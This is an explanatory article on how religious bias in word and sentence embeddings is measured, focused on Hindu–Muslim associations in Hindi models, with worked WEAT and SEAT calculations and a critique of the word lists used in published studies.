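# Religious bias in language representations, and how cultural context decides which associations are harmful

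## What is religious bias in a language representation?

A language representation is the set of numbers software uses to represent words. It has a religious bias when the name of one religious community is systematically closer to words of praise, or of contempt, than the name of another. Translation systems, chatbots and many search engines first turn text into these numbers. The numbers are derived from very large collections of human writing, so they are influenced by what people repeatedly write about Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs or Christians.

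Most research on bias in language representations has dealt with gender and race, with Western societies in mind. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* that its methods do not carry over directly to India, where Christians, the usual majority in the West, make up about 2 per cent of the population and where people are also divided by caste and region. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In *Toward Cultural Bias Evaluation Datasets*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2023) use "bias" to mean a system's systematic and unfair discrimination against some people or groups in favour of others. A calculation can show that a difference is systematic, but judging whether it is unfair requires knowledge of the society in which the words are used, and researchers often disagree about that judgement.

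### How words become vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word or a sentence. A program learns it from a corpus, or body of text, relying on an old observation in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. GloVe, a widely used method, first counts how often each pair of words in the corpus occurs within a few words of each other. It gives every word a vector of random numbers, then gradually adjusts the vectors until the product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries), plus a small correction for each word, comes close to the logarithm of the pair's count. FastText, another common method, adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector predicts the words around it, and builds that vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling. Neither method uses a dictionary. *Socially Aware Bias Measurements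 for Hindi Language Representations* (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2021) examines Hindi GloVe vectors with 300 entries each.

To compare two words, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of length, which often reflects how common a word is. A high cosine is evidence that two words appear in similar contexts, and of little else. For example, "love" and "hate" are close neighbours in many embeddings because people use them in similar sentences.

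GloVe and FastText produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Malik and colleagues point out that the Hindi word *kumhar* is both the name of a caste and a word for the potter's trade. A static embedding blends the two uses into one vector. Contextual models such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so *kumhar* gets different vectors in a sentence about clay and in a marriage notice. Today's chat models also use contextual vectors. These models still learn from a corpus how to compute the vectors, so they can have the same bias as static embeddings. The bias is harder to locate because a word no longer has a single vector to look up.

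### How riot reporting could move a community's name

In South Asian usage, "communal violence" means violence between religious communities. Suppose a small newspaper archive mentions three invented communities, the As, the Bs and the Cs. Suppose also that each word's vector has two entries, the number of sentences in which the word appears with "riot" and the number in which it appears with "school".

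| Word | Sentences with "riot" | Sentences with "school" | Cosine with "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| As | 6 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Bs | 2 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Cs | 6 | 40 | 0.27 |

The As are far closer to "attack" than the Bs are, but the counts don't record who attacked whom. The cosine would be exactly the same if the As were the victims in all six riot reports. "As" and "attack" don't even have to appear in the same sentence, as long as both appear with "riot". The Cs appear in as many riot reports as the As, but they also appear in forty sentences about schools, and they end up furthest from "attack". How close a community's name is to "attack" therefore depends more on the share of its coverage that concerns violence than on the amount, and the community most exposed to this effect is one that newspapers mention mainly when there is trouble. Real embeddings have hundreds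 of entries and their arithmetic is harder to follow, but they have the same weakness.

This kind of lopsided coverage exists. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fonseca and others, who found that news about "lower caste" groups focused excessively on prejudice, violence and conflict and ignored other aspects of their lives.

Scores from actual text are smaller and less consistent than the invented ones. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes producing synthetic training text for Indian languages, lists scores for single Hindi words in textbook-style passages, positive where a word leans towards Islam and negative where it leans towards Hinduism. "Extremist" scored 0.131 and "violent" 0.056, while "spiritual" scored −0.168 and "sacred" −0.105. Yet "aggressive" leaned slightly towards Hinduism (−0.031) and "peaceful" very slightly towards Islam (0.012). An attempt to remove the bias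 lowered "violent" to 0.048 and left "extremist" almost unchanged at 0.130. Because these are generated textbook passages, not riot reports, the scores cannot establish where the pattern came from, but they show that it can appear in text that isn't about riots.

### Associations, stereotypes and harms

A figure like that 0.131 measures an association, which is a link between a group and a word or trait, whether harmful or not. Many associations are ordinary knowledge. A model that failed to connect mosques with Islam would be worse, and Malik and colleagues test for such links separately from those they regard as bias.

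A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a group. People hold stereotypes whether or not a model has learned them, so Bhatt and colleagues asked people about them directly. They paid six annotators from different parts of India to judge pairs such as "Bihari" (a person from the state of Bihar) and "labourer" by whether society widely holds the stereotype, not whether they believed it themselves. An association that matches no stereotype may be an accident of the corpus, and a widely known stereotype may barely appear in the text a model learns from.

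A harmful association can affect how people are portrayed or what they receive. A story generator that keeps casting Muslims as terrorists demeans Muslims even if nobody bases a decision on the story. Researchers call this representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system treats members of a group worse and they lose something concrete as a result, such as a job interview, a loan or the chance to be heard on a public website.

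Bhatt and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from Indian English-language news and magazines and swapped the identity terms in them, which are words that name a group, such as "Hindu" or "Sikh". They then rated every version with a standard sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the rating and "Jain" and "Christian" raised it, even though the rest of the sentence was unchanged. This result concerns how religious groups are portrayed, but if a website used the same classifier to decide which comments to hide, people who mentioned their religion could also lose their audience.

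Das and colleagues describe a case in which users did lose out. In earlier research on the question-and-answer site Quora, they found that human moderators inferred Bengali users' religion and nationality from the way they wrote, favoured the dialect of Indian Hindus and marginalised that of Bangladeshi Muslims. This is evidence of the harm, but not of a fault in any embedding. Showing that a biased embedding harms users takes separate evidence because, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge, bias measured inside an embedding may not correlate with bias in the task that uses it.

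Assuming in advance which community comes off worse would also be a mistake. *Purdah and Patriarchy*, a 2025 paper, scored text that models generated in South Asian languages against a list of culturally specific bias terms. Hindu identities scored higher for bias on average than Muslim ones, and the paper attributes this partly to texts that tied Hindu women to domesticity.

### Majorities and minorities in South Asia

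Hindus made up 79.4 per cent of India's population in 2020 and Muslims 15.4 per cent, according to projections that the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, released in November 2026 (Mohan 2026, *Hindu Population To Fall To 75.8% By 2070*). "Other religions", which in Pew's data includes Sikhs and Jains but not Christians or Buddhists, made up under 3 per cent, or 36 million people (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues 2025, *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*). All of these figures are estimates. India last held a census in 2011 (Firoz 2026, *The Census 2027 Explained*). The next census will count people door to door in most of the country from 25 January to 28 February 2027, and will ask about both religion and caste (Ranjan 2026, *Census 2027*).

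Even an official count of religions depends on someone's decision about how to classify people. In the 2023 census, the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics counted 231.7 million Muslims among 240.5 million people, or 96.4 per cent. Hindus make up about 2.2 per cent if one combines two separate columns in the census table, "Hindu Jati" and "Scheduled Castes", the official term for communities at the bottom of the caste order. The table also lists Ahmadis separately from Muslims, although Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims.

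More than 91 per cent of Bengalis in Bangladesh are Muslim, according to the 2022 census figure that Das and colleagues use. Hindus make up about 8 per cent of the country's population, according to the Pew figures that Newslaundry (2024) reports. In India, roughly four in five people are Hindu, and in Pakistan roughly one in fifty. The partition of 1947 created "Hindu-majority India and Muslim-majority Pakistan", in the words of the Pew Research Center, and Bangladesh was the eastern part of Pakistan until 1971.

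Bengali speakers fall on both sides of this division. Das and colleagues report that 71 per cent of them are Muslim and 28 per cent Hindu, and that 59 per cent are Bangladeshi and 38 per cent Indian. A Bengali corpus may therefore mix writing from Bangladesh, where Muslims are the large majority, with writing from the Indian state of West Bengal, where Hindus are the majority. A model trained on this mixture learns one set of vectors from both societies, although the majority religion in each is a minority religion in the other.

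### Surnames, aunts and the word for water

Much South Asian text conveys a person's religion without naming it. A proxy is an indirect sign from which a reader or program can infer that religion. Bhatt and colleagues describe personal names and dialect features as important proxies in India.

Names work as proxies for religion because religious communities choose them from different sources. Das and colleagues explain that Bengali Hindus often name children after figures in religious legend, and Bengali Muslims after prophets and caliphs. Most Bengali readers would therefore take Saraswati Ghosh for a Hindu and Abdur Rahman for a Muslim. These habits are strong but have exceptions. Words for relatives also differ by religion. A Bengali Hindu typically calls an elder sister *didi* and a mother's sister *masi*, while a Bengali Muslim says *apa* and *khala*. A reader could probably infer a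 family's religion from the sentence "apa goes to the school in our neighbourhood" alone.

A word that signals religion in one language may not do so in another. In Bengali, *nani* for a mother's mother suggests a Muslim family, since Hindus say *didima*. Hindi speakers of either religion say *nani*, so a researcher who used a Bengali list of such words for Hindi would wrongly treat *nani* as a sign of religion.

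Surnames in India often reveal caste as well as religion. Das and colleagues compiled names for a Bengali test set, starting from a 1972 study by Dil. Its Hindu surnames, such as Banerjee and Chatterjee, came disproportionately from dominant castes, so they added surnames common in underprivileged castes, including Das and Barman, and checked these against government lists. Comparing Banerjee and Chatterjee with Rahman and Khan would compare upper-caste Hindus with Muslims, so any difference could be due to caste, religion or both. Researchers have little to help them separate the two. Bhatt and colleagues know of no large Indian resource that links names to groups as US census data do for race.

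Religion is also hard to separate from nationality, most visibly in everyday vocabulary. Bengali has two common words for water, *jol* and *pani*. Dil attributed the choice between them to religion, with Hindus saying *jol* and Muslims *pani*, whereas a 2016 study by Sinha and Basu attributed it to nationality, Indian or Bangladeshi. People associate regional dialects with caste as well as religion. They link the Bangal dialect of the east to Muslim and Dalit (historically treated as untouchable) farming communities, and the Ghoti dialect of West Bengal to the upper-caste Hindu elite.

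Das and colleagues labelled word pairs like *jol* and *pani* by nationality, while admitting that this makes minorities such as Bangladeshi Hindus hard to identify. A program that instead took Bangladeshi vocabulary as a sign of Islam, and Indian vocabulary as a sign of Hinduism, would tend to misclassify Bangladeshi Hindus and Muslims who are not Bangladeshi. The population shares above give an idea of how many people that is. If 59 per cent of Bengali speakers are Bangladeshi and 91 per cent of those are Muslim, then Bangladeshi Muslims are about 54 per cent of all Bengali speakers, against 71 per cent for Muslims as a whole. Roughly a quarter of Bengali-speaking Muslims are therefore not Bangladeshi, and by the same arithmetic about one in six Bengali-speaking Hindus is Bangladeshi.

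## How do word and sentence association tests work?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how close two sets of words lie to two other sets. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced it, modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. Most people sort faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as evidence of an association. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction time.

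### From cosines to an effect size

The test takes two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Malik and colleagues built one for Hindi in which X contains seven positive adjectives, such as *shant* (calm) and *dayalu* (kind), and Y contains seven negative ones, such as *hinsak* (violent) and *krodhi* (angry). A contains nine Hindu surnames, and B contains nine Muslim surnames.

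Each target word w first gets a score of its own:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over every a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over every b in B

An adjective with a positive score lies closer, on average, to the Hindu surnames, and one with a negative score lies closer to the Muslim surnames. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

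S grows with the number of words, so researchers usually report the effect size d. It uses averages, and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the target words' scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

When X and Y are equally long, d lies between −2 and 2. It can reach 2 only if all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share a lower one. The division also removes the scale, so d would stay the same if every score shrank to a hundredth of its size. A large d therefore means that the two lists' scores overlap little, though their averages may differ only slightly.

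The WEAT's effect size, d, can't be compared with effect sizes from psychology, because the "subjects" in a WEAT are words and d depends on how much those words differ from one another. Caliskan and colleagues obtained a d of 1.81 for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family, while a study of human volunteers had found 0.72. The higher value doesn't show that the embedding is more prejudiced than the volunteers.

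The last step is a permutation test. If an adjective's closeness to the surnames had nothing to do with whether it is positive or negative, other ways of dividing the same adjectives into two equal lists should often give a difference just as large. The program pools X and Y, divides the pool into new lists Xᵢ and Yᵢ, and computes S again. It does this for every possible division, or for a large random sample (Malik and colleagues drew 10,000):

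p = share of divisions for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) ≥ S(X, Y, A, B)

A small p means that few other ways of dividing the adjectives separate them as well as the real division does. The surnames stay fixed, so p doesn't show whether nine other Hindu surnames and nine other Muslim ones would have produced the same result.

### A large effect from four words

Suppose a test has only two positive adjectives, *shant* and *dayalu*, with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, and two negative ones, *hinsak* and *krodhi*, with scores of −0.05 and 0.05. (These scores are invented.) The positive adjectives average 0.15 and the negative ones 0, so the mean difference is 0.15. The four scores average 0.075 and differ from that average by 0.125, 0.025, −0.125 and −0.025. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, about 0.0901. The effect size is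 0.15 / 0.0901, or about 1.66. Some programs instead use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared differences by three instead of four and gives an effect size of about 1.44.

On a scale that ends at 2, 1.66 looks like strong evidence. But there are only six ways to divide four words into two pairs:

| Pair treated as positive | Pair treated as negative | S |
|---|---|---|
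| shant, dayalu (the real division) | hinsak, krodhi | 0.30 |
| shant, krodhi | dayalu, hinsak | 0.20 |
| shant, hinsak | dayalu, krodhi | 0.00 |
| dayalu, krodhi | shant, hinsak | 0.00 |
| dayalu, hinsak | shant, krodhi | −0.20 |
| hinsak, krodhi | shant, dayalu | −0.30 |

Only the real division reaches 0.30, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few words, no scores could give a smaller p. With seven adjectives on each side, there are 3,432 possible divisions, and p can fall to about 0.0003. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size in a permutation test does not guarantee greater statistical significance.

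The p-value also depends on how the program handles ties. Caliskan and colleagues describe p as the chance of a difference as large as the observed one "or greater", but their formula counts only strictly greater differences. For the four adjectives, that formula gives p = 0, which a reader could mistake for certainty.

In this example, the scores of the two negative adjectives average zero, so "violent" and "angry" together are no closer to Muslim surnames than to Hindu ones. The whole effect comes from "calm" and "kind" lying closer to Hindu surnames. An embedding in which Muslim surnames lay near insults and Hindu surnames had no unusual neighbours could give the same d. The scores of the individual words are needed to tell whether a community is associated with contempt or only with less praise than another.

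### Nearly empty sentences

Contextual models need a sentence to work from, so a list of isolated words suits them badly. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into several short sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", and runs the WEAT calculation on the vectors of the whole sentences. Researchers call these sentence templates "bleached" because the words around the inserted word should add as little meaning as possible. Many models produce one vector per word, which the tester must reduce to one vector per sentence. May and colleagues averaged the word vectors for ELMo and used the vector of the marker at the start of each sentence for BERT.

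Malik and colleagues translated these templates into Hindi, dropped the ambiguous ones and added others from colloquial speech. Adjectives go into four templates: *yeha … hai* and *ye … hai* ("this is …"), and *veha … hai* and *vo … hai* ("that is …"). Names go into eight templates, including *iska naam … hai* ("this person's name is …").

The seven positive adjectives thus become 28 sentences, and so do the seven negative ones. This makes p much smaller without adding much evidence. Suppose each of the four adjectives in the worked example goes into four templates, and the templates don't change the adjective's score. The effect size is still 1.66. But the resulting 16 sentences can be split into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, so p falls from 1/6 to 1/12,870, even though the test still uses only four adjectives. A stricter permutation test would keep all the sentences made from one adjective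 together when reshuffling.

After trying to remove religious bias from their Hindi GloVe vectors, Malik and colleagues measured an effect size of d = 0.71 (p = 0.10) for single words and d = 0.70 (p = 0.00, rounded) for sentences. The effects were nearly equal, but only the sentence result was significant. In English, May and colleagues also found more significant associations with sentence tests, but larger ones with word tests.

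### Lists of unequal length and models with many layers

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, changed the test statistic so that it would work in 24 languages besides English. For their dataset, WEATHub, native speakers corrected machine translations of the English lists. The speakers could also give several translations of one word, add masculine and feminine forms, and contribute five further words per category from their own language. The resulting lists often differ in length, which breaks the original sum. If three positive adjectives and two negative ones all score 0.10, S is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, although the lists don't differ at all. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with means:

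S′(X, Y, A, B) = mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y

In this example S′ is 0, as it should be. The effect size formula needed no change because its numerator was already a difference between means.

They also treat a negative effect with p above 0.95 as significant in the reverse direction. This is reasonable when nobody knows in advance which community an embedding is biased against, but it raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

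Contextual models are harder to test because they offer several vectors for the same word in a sentence. BERT recomputes every vector at each of its layers, and it splits uncommon words into pieces that each have their own vector. A tester can use the input layer, the last layer or an average of all layers, and either the first piece of a word or an average of its pieces. Mukherjee and colleagues compared nine such methods, plus FastText, by sensitivity, which they define as the average variance of the cosine distances between words within each list. BERT's input layer, whose vectors are static, had the highest sensitivity, followed by FastText. They wanted contextual vectors, so they chose the next best method, an average over all hidden layers and all pieces of the word.

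This gives other researchers a rule to follow, but high variance is a doubtful reason to trust a measurement, because a method that scattered related words at random would also produce it. The choice of method can also change the result. In one of their Chinese tests, on disability and gender, using the first piece of each word gave a significant reversed bias, while averaging the pieces gave none.

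### How much depends on the word lists

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for the evidence a bias measure needs before anyone relies on it. The most obvious weak point is the choice of words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited works on bias. Seven of the works reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from the social sciences, often with little thought about whether the words suited a new corpus. Some lists themselves reflected prejudices. One list for "unpleasant" included "divorce" and "poverty", and one for domestic work included "mom".

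To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno took six lists of female words from five earlier papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across the six lists in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels. They varied widely in one trained on reviews of history and biography, so a researcher could have reported a strong or a weak association depending on which published list they picked. Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well pairs of lists separate the vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933. Two lists of Black and white American surnames scored 0.050, which is unsurprising because both included Harris and Robinson.

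The Hindi lists of Malik and colleagues have similar problems. Their Hindu surnames include Singh, which most Sikh men also have, and Chaudhary, which is also common among Muslims. Five of the 14 adjectives in their religion tests, including *ucch* (high) and *neech* (low), also appear in their test for caste bias. One of the religion tests uses religious terms instead of surnames, and its Hindu list includes *brahmin*, which is also on their list of upper-caste names. That test therefore mixes caste with religion, as many Indian surnames do.

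A list of names can also mix religion with gender. *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) ran sentence tests on words for violence and non-violence and on common first names of Hindu and Muslim men and women, 14 for each group. In English sentences, with the Indian model MuRIL, comparing Hindu women's names with Muslim men's names gave an effect of 1.03, which means the Muslim names were closer to violence. Comparing Hindu men's names with Muslim women's names gave −1.14, which means the Hindu names were closer. When both religions' lists included men's and women's names, the effect was −0.06. A list with more men's names for one religion than for the other could therefore produce an apparent religious bias in either direction.

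Malik and colleagues report that adjectives selected for Hindi gave a higher score than adjectives translated from an English list (1.55 against 0.93 in the surname test), and conclude that the selected words capture more of the bias. This may be right, since translated lists contain words that few Hindi speakers use. But choosing words to express a known prejudice also tends to raise the score. Neutral control words would help to tell these explanations apart. For example, if *hinsak* ("violent") lies nearer to Muslim surnames than to Hindu ones, researchers would need to check whether "wooden" and "rectangular" do too. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the field for usually working with small word lists, and notes that many studies use no such controls.

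### Erratic results from sentence tests

May and colleagues were the first to question their own method. The contrast between flowers and insects works as a check because it should appear in any model that has learned ordinary English. For single words, the effect was 1.50 in GloVe vectors, but only 0.22 in BERT and −0.03 in ELMo, neither of which was significant. The effect became significant in BERT and ELMo only when the words were placed in sentences. BERT had probably learned the association, but the test failed to detect it.

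Nearly identical tests also gave conflicting results. One test compares mathematics and art with male and female words, and another does the same for science and art. Both gave p = 0.00001 for GloVe sentences, but the mathematics and science tests gave 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT, an early OpenAI model. In ELMo, three tests of European American and African American names gave p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001 as the word lists became shorter, although shorter lists should make an association harder to detect. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot rule one out, and that a bias it detects may not extend to other words and sentences.

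They suspected that the templates carry more meaning than they appear to, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness in such models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) provides some evidence for the first suspicion. It compared nine supposedly bleached templates on gender bias. Empty templates should have given similar results, but the correlations between them were very weak, and some were negative.

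Sahoo and colleagues tested whether models place Muslim or Hindu names closer to violent words. In English, five of ten models placed the Muslim names closer, and the other five placed the Hindu names closer. In Hindi, all eight models placed the Muslim names closer. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, since they learned from different text. Still, the English results fit poorly with their summary that the violence bias is usually against Muslims in all the models and both languages.

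### Do the scores predict what an application does?

Association scores can reflect real-world statistics. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female words than to male ones, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. They also described how an association could affect an application, using the example of a crude program that rates a film review by adding up how pleasant each word's neighbours are. If African American names lie closer to unpleasant words, a review that mentions an actor with such a name gets a lower rating. In this program the bias passes directly from the vectors to the result, but most applications train a further model on labelled examples, and that model may ignore the association, strengthen it or pick up a different bias from the labels.

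Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether an embedding's WEAT score tracks bias in applications built on it. They trained an embedding, scored it with WEAT, built an application on it and measured the difference in errors between groups. Then they made the embedding more or less biased, by removing up to 5 per cent of the training text or by shifting the finished vectors, and repeated the measurements. They did this across hundreds of models, for hate speech detection in English and Spanish and for coreference resolution (working out which person a pronoun refers to) in English only. The WEAT score and the application's bias rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but most showed no correlation or a negative one. They advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

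One objection to this comparison is that the WEAT lists and the application tests contained different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 between the groups in coreference, on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

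An earlier result makes that partial success less reassuring. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a different measure of gender bias inside models, which had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in application bias when they computed it on another dataset (r² = 0.025). Matching the words removes a flaw in the comparison, but it may create agreement that exists only for those words. A developer who wants a warning before building an application also has no application test to take the words from.

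The doubt extends to newer models. Malik and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Cao and others, on contextual models, as another reason to be cautious about their own scores. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and its review of earlier work notes that an association score can change while the system's behaviour stays the same.

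These experiments don't settle the question for religion in South Asia. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied gender and, in Spanish, migrants. Malik and colleagues also wanted to test applications in Hindi, but reliable Hindi datasets were too scarce, and the models they tried already performed poorly on the ones that existed.

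## What religious bias has been found in Hindi embeddings?

Tests on Hindi embeddings have repeatedly found that words of praise are more closely associated with Hindu names and religious terms, and words of contempt with Muslim ones. The most detailed evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who looked for bias by religion, caste, gender and occupation in two embeddings. For religion, they compared only Hindus and Muslims, so their scores don't cover Sikhs, Christians or Jains.

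### Two embeddings from one corpus

Malik and colleagues used existing GloVe and ELMo embeddings from *A Passage to India* (Saurav, Saunack and colleagues, 2021), which built embeddings for 14 Indian languages. The Hindi corpus has about 48 million sentences. About 44 million come from one collection, HinMonoCorp, and the rest come from Wikipedia, news sites, film reviews and texts on tourism and health. Whatever these embeddings associate with Hindus and Muslims therefore comes mostly from HinMonoCorp, and neither team examined what it contains about either community.

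For GloVe, Saurav and colleagues counted two words as occurring together if they were within 15 words of each other. A window this wide can pair a surname with an adjective that describes someone else in the sentence.

The ELMo model is fairly weak. Saurav and colleagues trained it for about a day on one graphics processor, and it reached a perplexity of 518. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts words, and 518 means that its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 518 equally likely words. The same procedure gave 145 for Punjabi and 82 for Telugu, although values for different languages are only roughly comparable.

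### The word lists

The two tests for religious bias use the same 14 words of praise and contempt. One compares them with religious terms and the other with surnames.

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | shikshit (educated), veer (brave), ucch (high), sahsi (courageous), shant (calm), dayalu (kind), safal (successful) |
| Negative adjectives | neech (low), ghrana (hatred), ashikshit (uneducated), hinsak (violent), krodhi (angry), nirdayi (merciless), atyachaari (tyrannical) |
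| Hindu terms | hindu, bhagwan (God), geeta (the Bhagavad Gita), brahmin, pandit (priest or scholar), mandir (temple), ram (the god Rama), vrat (fast) |
| Muslim terms | musalman (Muslim), allah, quran, shiya (Shia), sunni, masjid (mosque), muhammad, roza (fast) |
| Hindu surnames | Sharma, Verma, Agrawal, Gupta, Chauhan, Bansal, Mittal, Singh, Chaudhary |
| Muslim surnames | Yusuf, Malik, Khan, Ansari, Sheikh, Abdullah, Ahmad, Pathan, Mirza |

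Malik and colleagues took the religious terms from Wikipedia's glossaries of Hinduism and Islam, and the surnames from websites about family and baby names. They chose adjectives that Hindi speakers commonly use for praise or blame, citing a 2007 article on caste and economic discrimination.

For comparison, they also ran both tests with adjectives from an English list, translated with Google Translate. The table gives the effect sizes. A positive value means that words of praise are more strongly associated with the Hindu list than words of contempt are. The last row is a check on religious knowledge.

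| Test | GloVe words, translated adjectives | GloVe words, Hindi adjectives | GloVe sentences, Hindi adjectives | ELMo sentences, Hindi adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious terms | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Surnames | 0.93 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| Religious knowledge | – | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.23 |

All the GloVe results are significant, with p at 0.01 or below. Malik and colleagues give no p-values for ELMo.

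ELMo scores lower than GloVe for religious bias on the same sentences, but it also scores lower on religious knowledge. This suggests that ELMo learned less about religion, not that it is less prejudiced. It did learn grammar, scoring 1.78 to GloVe's 1.63 on a test of whether adjectives with masculine and feminine endings go with the right gender.

### Better words, or more loaded ones?

Malik and colleagues think Hindi word lists capture more of the bias than English ones. Their gender tests give this view some support, because the English lists in those tests included "NASA" and "Shakespeare", which are of little use in a Hindi test.

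For religion, though, the two sets of adjectives differ in what they describe as well as in language. The English words come from a test of racial bias and express general pleasantness or unpleasantness, such as "love" and "peace". The Hindi words nearly all describe a person's character or standing, so they fit surnames well but fit words like "temple" or "fast" poorly. This would explain why switching to the Hindi list raised the surname score by 0.62 but the religious-terms score by only 0.23. A good Hindi translation of "kind", "violent" and "uneducated" might have worked just as well as the Hindi list.

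How the lists were made is also a reason for caution. Malik and colleagues write in their appendix that they built their own lists because translated ones "did not provide us with any significant evidence of bias". This is wrong for the religion tests, where the translated adjectives gave 1.05 and 0.93, both with p = 0.00. Still, the statement means that they knew the results from the translated lists when they chose new ones.

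The occupation test clearly shows how much the choice of adjectives can matter. It compares urban jobs such as banker and manager with rural ones such as farmer and blacksmith. The score was −0.08 with translated adjectives and 1.58 with Hindi ones, the largest jump in any of the tests. But the Hindi list includes *ameer* (rich) and *gareeb* (poor). Bankers are on average richer than farmers, so some of the 1.58 probably reflects real differences in income.

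Using word lists from native speakers doesn't always raise a bias score. Mukherjee and colleagues found significant gender bias in German with machine-translated words, but it was no longer significant when they used human translations together with words added by German speakers. Those speakers were adding to neutral categories, though, and had no prejudice to look for. A fairer test for Hindi would ask one group of speakers for everyday words of praise and insult without telling them why, and have someone else make the comparison with religion.

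Even the translated adjectives, which nobody selected with Indian religions in mind, gave effect sizes of around 1, so none of this makes the bias an artefact.

### What brahmin, Singh and Malik do to the comparison

Brahmins stand at the top of the traditional caste order, and *ucch* and *neech* are the ordinary Hindi words for "high" and "low" caste, so *brahmin* could shift the score more than most stray words would. In an invented example, if *ucch* had a cosine of 0.4 with *brahmin* and 0.1 with each of the other seven Hindu terms, its average closeness to the Hindu list would be 0.1375 instead of 0.1. An increase of that size can matter because the differences that decide these tests are often below 0.1. *Brahmin* could also shift the score in the opposite direction, since writing about caste mentions Brahmins and "low" castes in the same sentences.

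In place of a caste name, the Muslim list has *shiya* and *sunni*, the two main branches of Islam. Newspapers often use these words together when they report sectarian fighting in other countries, and the Hindu list has no comparable words. Some of the association between Muslim terms and violence may therefore come from foreign news.

The vector for "Singh" mixes Sikhs with Hindus, and it also reflects famous people with the surname, which makes it a poor stand-in for the millions of others who have it. Manmohan Singh, a Sikh, was India's prime minister from 2004 to 2014, so a corpus that draws heavily on text from those years probably mentions him often. Similarly, "Khan" in a corpus with film reviews partly refers to three of the biggest stars in Hindi cinema.

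"Malik" is a less serious problem than it seems. In Latin letters it could be either the surname or the Hindi word for "owner", but the usual spellings differ in Devanagari, the script of the corpus: मलिक is the surname and मालिक means "owner". GloVe gives each spelling its own vector, so the two meanings mix only if the test used the wrong spelling. The published lists are in Latin letters, so they don't show which spelling the test used. Even when spelled correctly, the surname is an imperfect marker of religion, because many Hindus in north India are also called Malik.

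Caste affects the surname test more broadly. *BhashaKritika*, which has its own Hindi lists, classes Sharma, Verma and Agrawal as upper-caste names. These three make up a third of the Hindu surnames in the test, none of which is typical of Dalits. The score of 1.55 could therefore partly reflect the prestige of upper-caste Hindus. Names typical of Dalits might score closer to the Muslim ones.

A mixed-up name such as Singh most likely weakens the contrast between the lists, while *brahmin* and the upper-caste surnames could strengthen it. One could test this by leaving out each doubtful word in turn and recomputing the score, but Malik and colleagues report no such check.

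### Knowledge that a model should keep

Malik and colleagues use what they call a meaningful-encoding test to check for religious knowledge in the embeddings. The test compares seven Hindu terms, such as *mandir* and *geeta*, and seven Muslim terms, such as *masjid* and *quran*, with the names of the religions. The GloVe score is 1.75, close to the maximum of 2, so almost every term is more closely associated with its own religion than with the other.

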